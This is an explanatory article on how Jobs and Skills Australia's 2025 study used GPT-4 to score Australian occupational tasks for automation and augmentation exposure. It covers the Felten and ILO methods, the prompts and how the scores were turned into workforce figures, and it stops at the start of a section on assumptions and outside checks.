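# How Jobs and Skills Australia's 2025 generative AI study rated jobs for automation and augmentation

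## The study, its definitions and the earlier methods it drew on

Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025) is a government study of how generative AI, software that produces text, images and other content on request, could change work in Australia. Its main measures are two ratings for each task in an official list of the country's occupations, both produced by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. One rating estimates how far generative AI could take over the task, and the other estimates how far it could help a person do it.

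Jobs and Skills Australia (JSA) is a statutory body, established under an act of parliament. It began on 16 November 2022, and Jobs and Skills Australia (2022) described its purpose as providing independent advice on workforce, skills and training needs. For the AI study, JSA consulted more than 150 stakeholders and participants and published the results in three stages. The main report, released on 14 August 2025, contained the findings and ten recommendations. Five analysis papers followed on 2 September, covering exposure, adoption, adaptation, labour market dynamism and skills, together with eight case studies. The final release, on 30 September, added a sixth analysis paper on differences between groups of workers, two more case studies and a set of technical notes. The notes give the fullest account of how JSA produced its ratings, which the August report covered only in a short box.

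### Exposure, adoption and adaptation

Jobs and Skills Australia treats the effect of generative AI on work as a sequence of exposure, adoption and adaptation. Exposure is how far current technology could feasibly be applied to the tasks people do now, whether or not anyone applies it. Adoption is firms' and workers' actual use of the technology. Adaptation covers the later and deeper changes, when businesses rearrange production around the technology, workers move to new tasks and new occupations form.

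The ratings cover only the exposure stage. A task can have high exposure and still be done by people for reasons unrelated to software. JSA gives the example of communicating a legal judgment, which a machine might technically be able to do but a court is unlikely to allow. The ratings do not cover adaptation because they are based on a list of existing tasks, which omits tasks that do not exist yet.

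JSA divides exposure into two ways of using the technology, automation and augmentation. The main report defines automation as "technology undertaking tasks that were previously completed by people". Augmentation means that people keep doing the task with the help of a new tool, which they have to learn to use well.

If software records a meeting, writes the minutes and sends them round, the task is automated. If a clerk still writes the minutes, but starts from a machine transcript and asks a chatbot to tidy the wording, the task is augmented. JSA notes that automation often leaves a person supervising the process and checking the output, so the task could fit either definition if a clerk only reads through the software's minutes before they go out. Experience can also change how a task is classified. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, lowered some of their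 earlier automation scores for tasks such as taking meeting notes, because two years of use had shown that the work still needed substantial human effort.

Classifying a change as automation or augmentation does not determine whether anyone loses a job. Suppose a clerk spends forty hours a month on minutes and a new tool halves that. This is augmentation because a person still writes every set of minutes, but the work takes twenty fewer hours. The office might want minutes for meetings that used to go unrecorded, give the clerk other duties, let the clerk go home earlier, or cut the clerk's hours. JSA emphasises demand, arguing that higher productivity may raise a firm's need for labour if it can sell more or better output, but that otherwise the same output takes fewer hours.

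The effects of automation are similarly ambiguous. If software takes over a large share of an occupation's tasks, workers could be displaced, but the remaining tasks may become more valuable if they require human skill. Gmyrek and colleagues cite American bank tellers in the 1990s. Cash machines took over routine withdrawals, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and demand rose for tellers in roles that involved advice and more complex service. The definitions also don't show how wages will change. JSA points out that pay can rise even in occupations that don't directly use a new technology, because productivity gains elsewhere push up wages and customers keep paying for services they cannot easily replace. Minimum wages and regulated conditions also affect pay.

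### The Felten method

JSA did not use task ratings at the start of its study, when the most common measures of occupational exposure came from the work of Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. Several Australian reports had already used these measures, which are based on human abilities rather than tasks.

*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) describes how the method links ten applications of AI to 52 human abilities. The applications, which include image recognition, translation, language modelling and abstract strategy games, are ones whose progress the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had tracked. The abilities, which range from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness, come from O*NET, the United States Department of Labor's database of occupations. Survey respondents recruited through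 Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, judged how closely each application relates to each ability, producing 520 scores. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions that general perceptions gathered in this way may oversimplify what a job requires.

The rest is arithmetic. For each ability, the ten relatedness scores add up to an exposure figure, A. O*NET records how prevalent each ability is in each occupation (L) and how important it is there (I). The exposure of an occupation is the weighted average of its abilities' exposure:

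Exposure = Σ(A × L × I) ÷ Σ(L × I), summed over the 52 abilities.

An example with invented numbers and only two abilities shows how the weights affect the score. If oral comprehension has an exposure of 8 and arm-hand steadiness has an exposure of 1, an occupation with weights of three to one scores (24 + 1) ÷ 4, or 6.25. An occupation with weights of one to three scores (8 + 3) ÷ 4, or 2.75. Jobs that rely on language and reasoning therefore score higher than manual jobs.

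To adapt the measure to ChatGPT, Felten and colleagues kept the relatedness scores for language modelling and set the weight of the other nine applications to zero. The new scores correlated at 0.979 with the old ones, so the ranking of occupations changed little overall, although telemarketers moved to the top. Their exposure score is the same whether software gives them prompts during a call or a bot makes the call instead. Felten and colleagues intended this, and chose the word "exposure" to stay agnostic between substitution and augmentation.

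### Why JSA moved away from it

In the technical notes, Jobs and Skills Australia (JSA) gives three reasons for choosing a different method. First, a score that does not separate automation from augmentation leaves unclear what "exposure" means. (The notes have "augmentation and adaptation" here, which looks like a slip.) Second, occupations whose abilities correlate with language modelling receive the highest scores, which can exaggerate their exposure relative to others. JSA's example is that judges and barristers score higher than legal and court clerks. Third, the ten applications come from an old list, which JSA dates to 2010, and researchers have since identified further kinds of AI task, such as "Learning to Learn".

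The example of the judges shows that the Felten ranking is wrong only if exposure means automation. Few people would expect software to replace a judge before a court clerk, but a judge who reads, reasons and writes all day might well have more use for a language model than a clerk who files documents. JSA partly concedes this when it calls the scores possibly "augmentation-biased". The complaint about judges is therefore largely the same as the complaint that the ranking doesn't distinguish automation from augmentation.

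The objection about age is fair but not decisive, because Felten and colleagues could easily change the weights on their applications, as their 2023 version shows. Adding a new application would be harder, since it would require new survey data on how that application relates to all 52 abilities. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues argue that even after the 2023 adjustment, the scores do not isolate what generative AI in particular can do. The scores also do not distinguish replacement from assistance, which was reason enough for Jobs and Skills Australia to use a different method, since its study aimed to separate the two.

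### The ILO method and its rule for augmentation

JSA turned to a method that Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and David Bescond published in August 2023 at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. It assesses tasks directly instead of human abilities, on the reasoning that a job consists of several tasks and a technology may be able to perform only some of them.

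*Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024) describes the scoring method. A program sent GPT-4 the tasks of 436 occupational groups and prompted it to rate how feasible each task would be for GPT-4 or a similar model. It returned a score from 0 to 1 and a written justification for each task. A score of 1 meant that the software could do the task entirely without a human operator, and no task received it. The researchers checked the scores for consistency and for stability over time, and people reviewed the justifications. The use of a language model for scoring was justified partly by earlier American research by Eloundou and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's predictions were closely aligned with the views of 70 AI experts.

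All of these scores concern automation. GPT-4 gave no rating for augmentation, which the ILO researchers inferred afterwards from two statistics for each occupation: the mean of its task scores, and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread around that mean. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta give the cut-offs:

| Category | Mean score | Mean and standard deviation together |
|---|---|---|
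| Automation potential | above 0.6 | mean minus standard deviation above 0.5 |
| Augmentation potential | below 0.4 | mean plus standard deviation above 0.6 |
| "The big unknown" | between these two categories | no separate cut-off given |

Occupations outside all three categories counted as unaffected. An occupation with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1 passes the automation test, because even its less automatable tasks tend to score above 0.5. An occupation with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.3 counts as augmentable, because most of its tasks need a person but a few score high enough for software to take them over. An occupation with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1 fails the augmentation test, because its mean and standard deviation add up to only 0.45.

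The rule equates augmentation with partial automation. This has a clear logic, since a worker who hands over a few tasks and keeps the rest is in some sense working with the machine. But the rule would not count an occupation as augmentable if AI could help a little with every task and take over none, because its automation scores would all be low. In the ILO's 2025 update, Gmyrek and colleagues replaced the three categories with four rising grades of exposure, partly because one category, "the big unknown", had proved hard to interpret.

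### What JSA changed

JSA made two changes to the ILO's 2023 method. It applied the method to the task descriptions in version 1.3 (2013) of the Australian and New Zealand Standard Classification of Occupations (ANZSCO), and it had GPT-4 score every task a second time, for augmentation, with a separate prompt.

JSA replaced the ILO's international list of official tasks with an Australian one. According to Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, the ILO's 2023 scores cover 3,123 tasks from the documentation of ISCO-08, the international standard classification of occupations. The ILO's 2025 update also traces the earlier scores to those official descriptions. JSA's account therefore needs correcting where it says that the ILO method had GPT-4 generate the tasks for each occupation before evaluating them. JSA's own technical notes record the ILO's comment that both approaches used tasks from classification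 systems rather than AI-generated ones.

Scoring the ANZSCO tasks directly is a smaller step than JSA's description implies, but still useful. JSA also tested the alternative of applying the ILO's finished scores for international occupations to their nearest Australian equivalents. Direct scoring avoids the mismatches this conversion can cause and gives each Australian task its own score.

Jobs and Skills Australia (JSA) gives each task two scores from 0 to 1, one for automation (whether generative AI could undertake the task) and one for augmentation (whether it could assist or enhance the task). An occupation's score is the simple average of its task scores, calculated separately for automation and augmentation. Because augmentation has its own score, JSA no longer needed to infer it from the standard deviation of task scores, which it kept as a measure of spread.

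The ILO's rule and JSA's direct scoring can give different results for the same occupation. JSA's published figures for child care centre managers cover eight tasks. Seven, such as supervising carers and liaising with parents, have automation scores of 0.2 or 0.3, and the eighth, maintaining the centre's records and accounts, scores 0.7. The mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation about 0.15. Their sum, roughly 0.47, is well below the 0.6 that the ILO's rule requires, so the occupation would not have counted as augmentable on these scores. JSA's direct augmentation score for it is 0.65, because GPT-4 rated seven of the eight tasks at 0.6 or more for augmentation.

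A task can also score high on both measures. Maintaining the centre's records and accounts scores 0.7 for automation and 0.8 for augmentation, which makes it a strong candidate for both. The scores are not shares of a whole, and they do not indicate which use an employer would choose.

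## How GPT-4 scored each task

Each request to GPT-4 contained only the occupation's name and code, one task description and a few lines of instructions. The scores therefore depend heavily on how JSA worded the instructions and on how well the task descriptions match today's jobs.

### The task descriptions

The Australian Bureau of Statistics lists tasks for each unit group, ANZSCO's name for a four-digit occupation group. Most groups have several tasks, and a few have only one. The entries are short and general, such as "liaising with parents" and "complying with relevant government requirements and standards" for child care centre managers.

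JSA used the 2013 version of ANZSCO. Updated versions came out in 2021 and 2022, and the Occupation Standard Classification for Australia (OSCA) followed in November 2024, after the study had begun. JSA explains that most labour market and skills data still used the 2013 version, so scores for a newer classification would have been hard to combine with other figures. It adds that OSCA lists tasks only for detailed six-digit occupations, whereas JSA did most of its analysis at the four-digit level.

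The drawback is that the descriptions are old. JSA acknowledges that tasks have probably changed since 2013 and that the scores may give a dated view of some jobs. This is less of a problem for broad entries such as "liaising with parents", which is still accurate even if the centre now sends messages through an app. But GPT-4 could not rate work that the list omits, and a task that has largely disappeared since 2013 still counts towards its occupation's average.

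Jobs and Skills Australia (JSA) still labels the results as ANZSCO version 1.3 on the study's data page. The scores will become harder to use as more Australian data move to OSCA. Analysts could convert the existing scores, but this would cause mismatches wherever the two classifications divide occupations differently. They could instead have a model score OSCA's own task descriptions. JSA considers its method adaptable to OSCA.

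### The two prompts

The automation and augmentation prompts both begin with the occupation and its code and end with the task. For example, GPT-4 received the occupation "Child Care Centre Managers", the code 1341 and the task "Ensuring the centre is a safe area for children, staff and visitors".

In the automation prompt, JSA asked GPT-4 to score potential automation "with GPT Technology" between 0 and 1 and briefly justify the score, "given that the job is located in Australia". JSA also told GPT-4 to add no other commentary.

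In the augmentation prompt, JSA asked for a score for potential augmentation "with Generative AI". The score was to reflect how far generative AI could change the way people do the task so that labour productivity or output quality rises "without reducing the amount of labour required". JSA set the same range and again banned commentary, but did not ask for a justification.

GPT-4 scored the safety task 0.2 for automation and 0.6 for augmentation, which Jobs and Skills Australia (JSA) labels low and medium. JSA interprets the low automation score as meaning that software could do very little or none of the task, and that a person would have to do most of it in most situations. It interprets the medium augmentation score as meaning that generative AI tools would help this person, for instance with risk assessments or analysing safety data.

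JSA intends the scores for comparing tasks and occupations, and warns against treating them as shares of work automated or time saved. A score of 0.2 therefore does not mean that software could take over a fifth of the safety work. But JSA comes close to treating the score as a share when it says that "very little (if any)" of the task is automatable. The prompts allow this confusion because they give the ends of the scale but don't explain what a value such as 0.2 or 0.6 means.

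The scores also don't measure how well generative AI would perform, or how easily a centre could start using it. This matters for a safety task because a chatbot might help a manager draft a risk assessment quickly but leave out a broken gate.

### Differences between the prompts

JSA's prompt defined augmentation for GPT-4 but not automation, although the main report defines automation. GPT-4 could have scored automation as software doing the whole task unsupervised, or as software doing most of it while a person checks the result. A task such as keeping accounts might score quite differently under these two meanings.

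Another problem is that the prompt's definition of augmentation, read literally, is narrower than the one in JSA's main report. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, so if the amount of labour stays the same, productivity can rise only when people produce more. The prompt therefore counts more or better output from the same hours, but not the same output from fewer hours. A footnote in the main report includes both.

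If AI cuts the time a clerk spends on meeting minutes from forty hours a month to twenty, that is augmentation under the main report's definition. Under the prompt's wording, it would count only if the office used the saved time to produce more or better minutes.

JSA added the restriction to keep augmentation separate from automation, because a tool that cuts the labour a task needs looks rather like partial automation. But what happens to the saved hours depends on the employer and on demand, and a task description covers neither. GPT-4 had to either guess what would happen to those hours or ignore the restriction, and readers cannot tell from the scores alone which it did.

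The prompts also name different technologies. "GPT Technology" suggests language models like GPT-4, while "Generative AI" includes programs that make images, sound and video, so the two scores for a task such as designing a poster may refer to different tools. The mention of Australia probably matters less, because the ANZSCO code in both prompts already points to Australia or New Zealand. Like the ILO, JSA also assumed that people perform the tasks in a high-income country.

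These differences make the gap between a task's two scores hard to interpret, because some of it may come from the wording. When GPT-4 rated American occupations for an earlier study, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), two slightly different prompts produced average exposure scores of 0.33 and 0.26. Human raters' average was 0.29.

Prompt wording can also affect how tasks are ranked. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine language models rate 1,100 task-occupation pairs from a British survey of workers. They measured how consistently repeated ratings ranked the pairs, with 1 as perfect consistency. Rerunning an unchanged prompt gave 0.96 for one model and 0.89 for another. Small changes to the prompt, such as simpler phrasing or fewer worked examples, gave 0.85 in a test on a third model.

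If phrasing affected scores in JSA's study about as much as it did in the two earlier tests, phrasing alone probably does not explain a gap as wide as the one for the safety task, 0.2 against 0.6. But those tests compared versions of the same question, and JSA's two prompts differ by more than that. A small gap between a task's automation and augmentation scores deserves little weight.

### Controls on GPT-4's output

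A language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks its words partly at random from the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Jobs and Skills Australia set it at 0.3 to make the output "as deterministic as possible". A setting of 0 would have made the output more deterministic, but the difference probably had little effect on the ranking of tasks. Henseke and colleagues ran GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, five times at 0.2 and once at 0. The task ranking from the run at 0 had an average correlation of 0.91 with the rankings from the other five runs, which correlated with one another at 0.90.

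JSA also used function calling, an OpenAI feature that lets a programmer specify the fields a model must fill in. One field took a number from 0 to 1 and the other a justification of up to 150 characters. This gave JSA a usable score for every task, with no refusals or long discussions to interpret, but GPT-4 had to give a single number even when the description was too vague to support one. Henseke and colleagues instead had their models spread probabilities over four levels of exposure, reasoning that a broad activity such as problem solving may have parts that suit AI and parts that don't.

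JSA published GPT-4's justifications with the scores. These can expose a misunderstanding, for example if GPT-4 scored a physical task as if a robot would do it. They are weak evidence that a score is right, since a model can give a sensible-sounding reason for a bad rating. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) criticises exposure ratings that rest on a prompt alone, without explicit evidence or external validation. JSA's prompts do lack such evidence, as they contain nothing about how people carry out the task or how AI has performed on it. However, JSA did compare the finished scores with outside data.

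A formula from Henseke and colleagues helps to show what the controls can achieve. They treat the rating that a model r gives to a task as a sum of four parts:

Rating(r) = G + b + δ(r) + u(r)

Here G is the task's true exposure, and b is any error that all models share. δ(r) is the particular model's systematic tendency, such as scoring generously, and u(r) is any remaining error specific to that model's rating of that task, including chance. A low temperature reduces the error due to chance but does not reduce δ(r) or b, so GPT-4 could return the same wrong score every time.

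Using several models can reveal differences in δ(r), but not errors common to all of them. Henseke and colleagues give a reason to expect some shared errors. Language models probably learned from the same academic and policy writing about which jobs AI will affect, so their ratings may partly repeat the assumptions in that writing.

### Disagreement between models

JSA's published scores come from GPT-4 alone. Several later studies gave more than one model the same tasks and instructions, but none used ANZSCO tasks or JSA's prompts. They indicate how much the choice of model could affect scores, but they don't measure its effect on JSA's scores.

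In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) found large differences when three newer models applied the rules from *GPTs are GPTs* to American task descriptions. Those rules sort tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take, alone or with extra software. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) report in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* that the three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, agreed on only 57 to 73% of task labels. Mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

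Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found much closer agreement between models on their own index. It rates how feasible it would be to train AI on each of 17,951 American tasks through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Task scores from three models correlated at 0.87 to 0.90, and their average scores for occupations were also close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100.

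Part of this agreement comes from easy cases. Tasks that require a physical body automatically score zero. In the main version, 44% of tasks did so for this reason, and the models agreed on whether a task required a body at least 93% of the time. Agreement that a stonemason's work is physical raises the correlation, but it is not evidence that the models would agree about a manager's or an accountant's work. The instructions were also far more detailed than JSA's, with eight separate features for each model to rate.

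Two models can rank tasks in a similar order but give them different levels of exposure. Suppose one model scores four tasks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and another scores them at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The order is identical and the correlation is perfect, but the averages are 0.25 and 0.55. If a score above 0.45 counts as exposed, the first model's scores label no tasks as exposed and the second's label three, so the labels match for only one task.

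Henseke and colleagues found a similar pattern in the British study. Rank correlations across the nine models were 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. They also tested instructions that raised the time saving that counts as exposure from a quarter to a half. With one model, this cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but changed the order of tasks little. JSA's prompts did not set a minimum time saving, leaving the threshold to GPT-4.

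The evidence on ranking is not entirely consistent. In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Yin says that the models' rankings of jobs "barely correlate". But Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, report correlations above 0.88 between occupation scores from GPT-4 and the same three newer models. The published correlations are better evidence than a remark in a press article, and they fit the British results. Still, models' rankings do not always agree. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), which used language models to score cognitive aspects of work, two Claude models had a rank correlation of 0.75 on 114 tasks, but their correlations with an OpenAI model were only 0.43 and 0.27.

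On balance, JSA's scores are safer for comparing tasks than for judging how exposed any one task is. Labels such as "low" and "medium" depend on the overall level of the scores, and another model might well have given higher or lower scores overall. The safety task may be especially hard to score. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Exposure Scores* that the disagreements in Yin and colleagues' study were largest for supervisory jobs and for jobs that combine cognitive and physical work. Managing a child care centre involves both supervision and hands-on care.

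Any new scoring for OSCA would also be harder to interpret because scores depend on the model used. In the British study, switching between versions of Google's models changed the ranking about as much as switching between companies. If JSA scored OSCA's tasks with a newer model, an occupation's score could change because of the new task list, better technology or differences in how the new model rates tasks. JSA could isolate the effect of the task list by also scoring the old ANZSCO tasks with the newer model, but this would not separate progress in AI from a change in how the model rates.

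## From task scores to figures for the whole workforce

JSA averaged the task scores within each occupation, sorted the averages into bands from very low to high, and used census data to count the workers in each band. Its technical notes show the averaging for child care centre managers, whose task list is short enough to check by hand.

### One occupation, eight tasks

| Task (shortened) | Automation | Augmentation | Gap |
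|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising child carers | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Keeping the centre safe | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Providing care for children | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Complying with government requirements | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Developing programs for children | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Liaising with parents | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Recruiting staff and coordinating their development | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Maintaining records and accounts | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
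| Average | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

The eight automation scores add up to 2.5, for an average of 0.3125, which Jobs and Skills Australia rounds to 0.31. The augmentation scores add up to 5.2, for an average of 0.65.

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Dividing the sum of squared distances by eight, the number of tasks, gives a standard deviation of about 0.15 for automation and 0.11 for augmentation. The record-keeping task accounts for about four fifths of that sum for automation. The other seven tasks' automation scores average 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

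A standard deviation of 0.15 therefore shows that the task scores vary, but not how they are distributed. A job with four tasks at 0.16 and four at 0.46 would have the same mean and almost the same standard deviation, but no single task would stand out as a candidate for automation. Only the individual task scores distinguish the two jobs. For the few occupations with a single listed task, the standard deviation is zero because there is only one score, not because the work is uniform.

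The managers' mean and standard deviation add up to 0.47. This is below the ILO's cut-off of 0.6 for augmentation, and also below the cut-off of 0.5 that Gmyrek and colleagues give in the 2025 journal version of the ILO study. The rule would class the managers as "not affected".

With the lower cut-off, the occupation narrowly misses counting as augmentable. If GPT-4 had given record-keeping 0.8 for automation, the sum would have reached 0.51 and the occupation would have qualified. That score would not have been unusual, since Gmyrek and colleagues list a similar task, maintaining records of stock levels and financial transactions, at 0.8. Under their rule, a small change to one automation score can determine whether a job is augmentable. The same change would have left JSA's augmentation average at 0.65.

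### Equal weights

A simple average gives every listed task the same weight, regardless of how long it takes or how much it matters. JSA gives the example of a surgeon, whose average could be low if surgery were the only task that generative AI could augment, even though surgery is the most important part of the job. Incidental work, such as a hairdresser's paperwork, can also inflate the average if it is listed as a separate task, because it then counts as much as styling hair.

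Equal weighting also makes the scores depend on how finely the list divides the work. For child care centre managers, records and accounts are a single entry. Splitting them into two entries, each scoring 0.7, would have raised the automation average from 0.31 to 0.36 without any change in the job.

The ILO researchers, Gmyrek and colleagues, made the same choice. They explain that the time people spend on each task probably varies between countries, and that labour force surveys lack the detail to measure it.

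Jobs and Skills Australia recalculated the scores, weighting each task by the estimated percentage of time it takes. It got the weights by matching the ANZSCO tasks to the Australian Skills Classification, a government database that estimates these percentages for specialist tasks. It found "no considerable differences" and kept the simple averages, partly because it thought the time weights might imply more accuracy than they had.

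This result is plausible because weights can move an average only as far as the task scores differ. If the managers' other seven tasks shared the remaining time equally, records and accounts would have to fill about 55% of their working time for the automation average to reach 0.5, the start of JSA's medium band. The augmentation average would enter the high band sooner, at about 42%. A large standard deviation helps identify the occupations whose averages depend most on the weights.

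The test does not fully resolve the surgeon objection, though, because the time spent on a task does not measure its importance. A surgeon may spend more of the week on consultations and notes than in the operating theatre. The differences could also be small overall but large in a few occupations.

### Bands and workers

Jobs and Skills Australia (JSA) calls a score high from 0.7 upwards, medium from 0.5, low from 0.25 and very low below that. These cut-offs are conventions, and the ILO study by Gmyrek and colleagues uses the same two lower boundaries but calls a score high only above 0.75. Tourism and travel advisers, with an automation score of 0.73, are therefore in JSA's high band but would be in the ILO's medium band.

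JSA did not apply its cut-offs consistently in the child care table. It labelled the three automation scores of 0.2 "low" when they should be "very low", and an augmentation score of 0.4 "medium" when it should be "low". The first mismatch may come from merging the bottom two bands, as JSA does in a summary table elsewhere. The second looks like an error. Neither affects the headline figures, which are based on occupation averages. The labels for the managers' two averages are correct.

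To move from occupations to people, JSA used employment counts from the 2021 Census. Every worker takes on the score of their occupation, so a large occupation counts for more than a small one. The main report gives this distribution:

| | Low or very low automation | Medium automation | High automation | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High augmentation | 17% | 12% | 2% | 31% |
| Medium augmentation | 49% | 5% | 2% | 56% |
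| Low or very low augmentation | 13% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| All workers | 79% | 17% | 4% | 100% |

Nearly half of all workers are in occupations rated low for automation and medium for augmentation, such as child care centre manager. Almost none are in occupations rated medium or high for automation but low for augmentation, so the jobs that look most open to automation also look open to augmentation.

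These are shares of workers, grouped by their occupation's average score. The 4% does not mean that software could do 4% of Australia's work. The 79% includes managers whose record-keeping scored 0.7. The figures also combine scores for recent technology with the mix of jobs in 2021, although JSA refers to the "current workforce".

Two slips in the main report can mislead a reader who quotes it. JSA writes that around 21% of "occupations" have a medium to high "likelihood" of automation. The 21% is the sum of the table's 17% and 4%, which are shares of workers, and the scores measure exposure, not likelihood. JSA also refers to 998 occupations at ANZSCO's four-digit level, but that level has only 358 groups. A figure close to 1,000 fits the six-digit occupations.

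The same weighting produces averages for groups of workers. Jobs and Skills Australia reports an average automation score of 0.41 for women and 0.34 for men, and an average augmentation score of 0.64 for women and 0.62 for men. Men and women in the same occupation have the same scores, so these gaps come entirely from differences in how men and women are distributed across occupations.

The difference in automation between women and men looks much larger when JSA counts people above a cut-off, with 7% of women in high-automation occupations against 1% of men. General clerks, whom JSA rates high for automation, have a lot of influence on this comparison because they make up 3.7% of female workers in a separate dataset for 2022–23. If their score had fallen just below the 0.7 cut-off, the figure for women would have been roughly half as large.

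The direction of the difference is more reliable. Both the averages and the shares are higher for women. Gmyrek and colleagues found the same pattern in high-income countries, where 7.8% of women's jobs and 2.9% of men's fell into their automation category.

### Does augmentation outweigh automation?

From these figures, Jobs and Skills Australia concludes that occupations have "a far greater potential" for augmentation than for automation. On its study page, it puts this more strongly, as a finding that generative AI is "more likely to augment jobs than replace them".

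The conclusion depends on comparing automation scores with augmentation scores, which came from different prompts and have no common unit. The scores can support the claim that general clerks are more exposed to automation than child care centre managers, because that claim compares two jobs on the same kind of score. It is much less clear that they can show a manager's work is more augmentable than automatable.

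For six of the managers' eight tasks, the augmentation score is exactly 0.4 higher than the automation score, even though the tasks are as different as keeping the centre safe and recruiting staff. The technology may really offer the same extra potential for assistance in all six, but GPT-4 may also have tended to give higher scores when asked about assistance, whatever the task. That tendency would make augmentation appear to outweigh automation almost everywhere, and JSA reports this pattern across all skill levels and specialisations.

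The headline figures allow a rough test of how large this tendency would have to be. If the augmentation prompt inflated every score by 0.2, an augmentation score of 0.7 would be equivalent to an automation score of 0.5. Then 31% of workers would be in occupations with at least medium augmentation, against 21% for automation. Augmentation would still be ahead, but the gap would hardly justify the word "far".

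A slightly larger bias would remove the difference between the average augmentation and automation scores. In *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, Lennox and Dixon (2026) calculate employment-weighted means of 0.638 for augmentation and 0.383 for automation from JSA's scores, a gap of about 0.26. Nobody has measured the bias, if there is one. In the earlier American tests, a small change to the prompt moved GPT-4's average by only 0.07, but the choice of model made a much larger difference. A bias of a quarter of a point would be large but possible.

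There are still good reasons to think the direction is right. Assisting with a task is usually easier than taking it over, since a tool that can write a whole set of minutes can also produce a draft for a clerk to correct. Software can also help with parts of tasks that need a person on site or someone to take responsibility. These reasons don't depend on GPT-4's ratings, so a higher average for augmentation is partly to be expected from the definitions alone.

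The automation scores alone provide some support. If a score below 0.5 means that software could not do most of an occupation's work, then 79% of workers are in jobs where people would still do much of it. This reading does not require comparing scales, but it depends on how high GPT-4's scores generally are, and another model's scores might be higher or lower overall.

The ILO's method provides further support, and it avoided the problem of two prompts by using only automation scores. Gmyrek and colleagues estimated that 13.4% of employment in high-income countries had augmentation potential and 5.5% had automation potential. The ratio is about 2.4 to 1, compared with nearly 8 to 1 between JSA's high-augmentation and high-automation shares. The ILO result is not fully independent, because its scores also came from GPT-4, and its ratio depends on the researchers' cut-offs. Worldwide, the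 researchers left 16.2% of employment unclassified, in a middle group they called "the big unknown".

The evidence suggests more potential for augmentation than for automation, but the scores don't show how much more. Calling augmentation "more likely" is a stronger claim, because it predicts what employers will do, and that also depends on what each option costs and how much an employer needs a person to check the work.

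JSA could have put automation and augmentation on one scale by asking GPT-4 to divide each task into parts that software could do alone, parts that a person could do better with its help, and parts that it would not change. JSA's findings that automation scores are highest in clerical and other middle-skill jobs, and that higher-skilled occupations are more open to augmentation, do not require a shared scale because each compares jobs on a single measure.

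### Turning scores into shares of tasks

JSA also used the scores in an economic simulation based on the Victoria University Employment Forecasting model. This model represents the whole economy, with wages and prices that respond to changes in production. JSA extended it so that a person could do each task unaided or with AI, or AI could do it alone. The model had to start from the percentage of each occupation's tasks that could fall into each of these groups, so JSA treated the scores as percentages, although it warns against reading them that way.

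To get from task scores to figures for the whole workforce, JSA used a Fréchet distribution, a curve with a long tail of high values. This shape reflects the idea that AI offers little advantage in most tasks but a very large one in a few. JSA fitted such curves to the occupations' scores, adjusted for tasks that might suit both automation and augmentation, and treated the results as the maximum shares that AI could eventually reach.

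Lennox and Dixon, economists at the centre that developed the model, later used a fuller version of this approach and set out the calculation. Leaving aside competition between the two uses, the share of an occupation's tasks for which AI is worth using is:

Share = 1 − exp[−(κ ÷ c)^α]

Here c is the cost of the AI method relative to unaided labour, before counting any gain in productivity. κ sets how productive AI generally is in the occupation, and α sets how thick the tail is. A lower α makes very large gains more common. Lennox and Dixon choose κ so that the share of tasks would equal JSA's score if AI services cost nothing. For an augmentation score of 0.65, that share would be 65%.

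The scoring does not justify treating an average score as a share of tasks. The managers' automation average of 0.31 would become 31% of tasks, but only one task in eight (12.5%) has an automation score of 0.5 or more. Seven in eight have an augmentation score that high. Lennox and Dixon also use the same α for every occupation, so JSA's standard deviations do not affect the shape of the curve.

The overlap between the two uses matters as well. Adding the managers' scores as if they were separate shares would leave only 4% of their tasks to people working without AI. If suitability for one use were unrelated to suitability for the other, the figure would be 24%. With the degree of overlap that Lennox and Dixon assume, it is about 34%. The same formula then assigns roughly 61% of tasks to augmentation and 5% to automation, because the two uses compete for many of the same tasks and augmentation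 usually wins. (The model itself uses broader occupation groups, so these figures only illustrate the method.)

Augmentation also exceeds automation in the results for the whole economy. In their main simulation, Lennox and Dixon find that people would do 46.7% of existing tasks with AI and that AI would automate 9.1%. The automated share ranges from 4.9% to 12.5% depending on how strong an overlap they assume, and they acknowledge that there is little evidence for choosing a value. They also say that augmentation leads across industries because it has higher scores in JSA's data. Any bias between the two prompts would carry through to the simulation's results, so they are not separate evidence that augmentation outweighs automation.

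## Assumptions, acknowledged limits and outside checks

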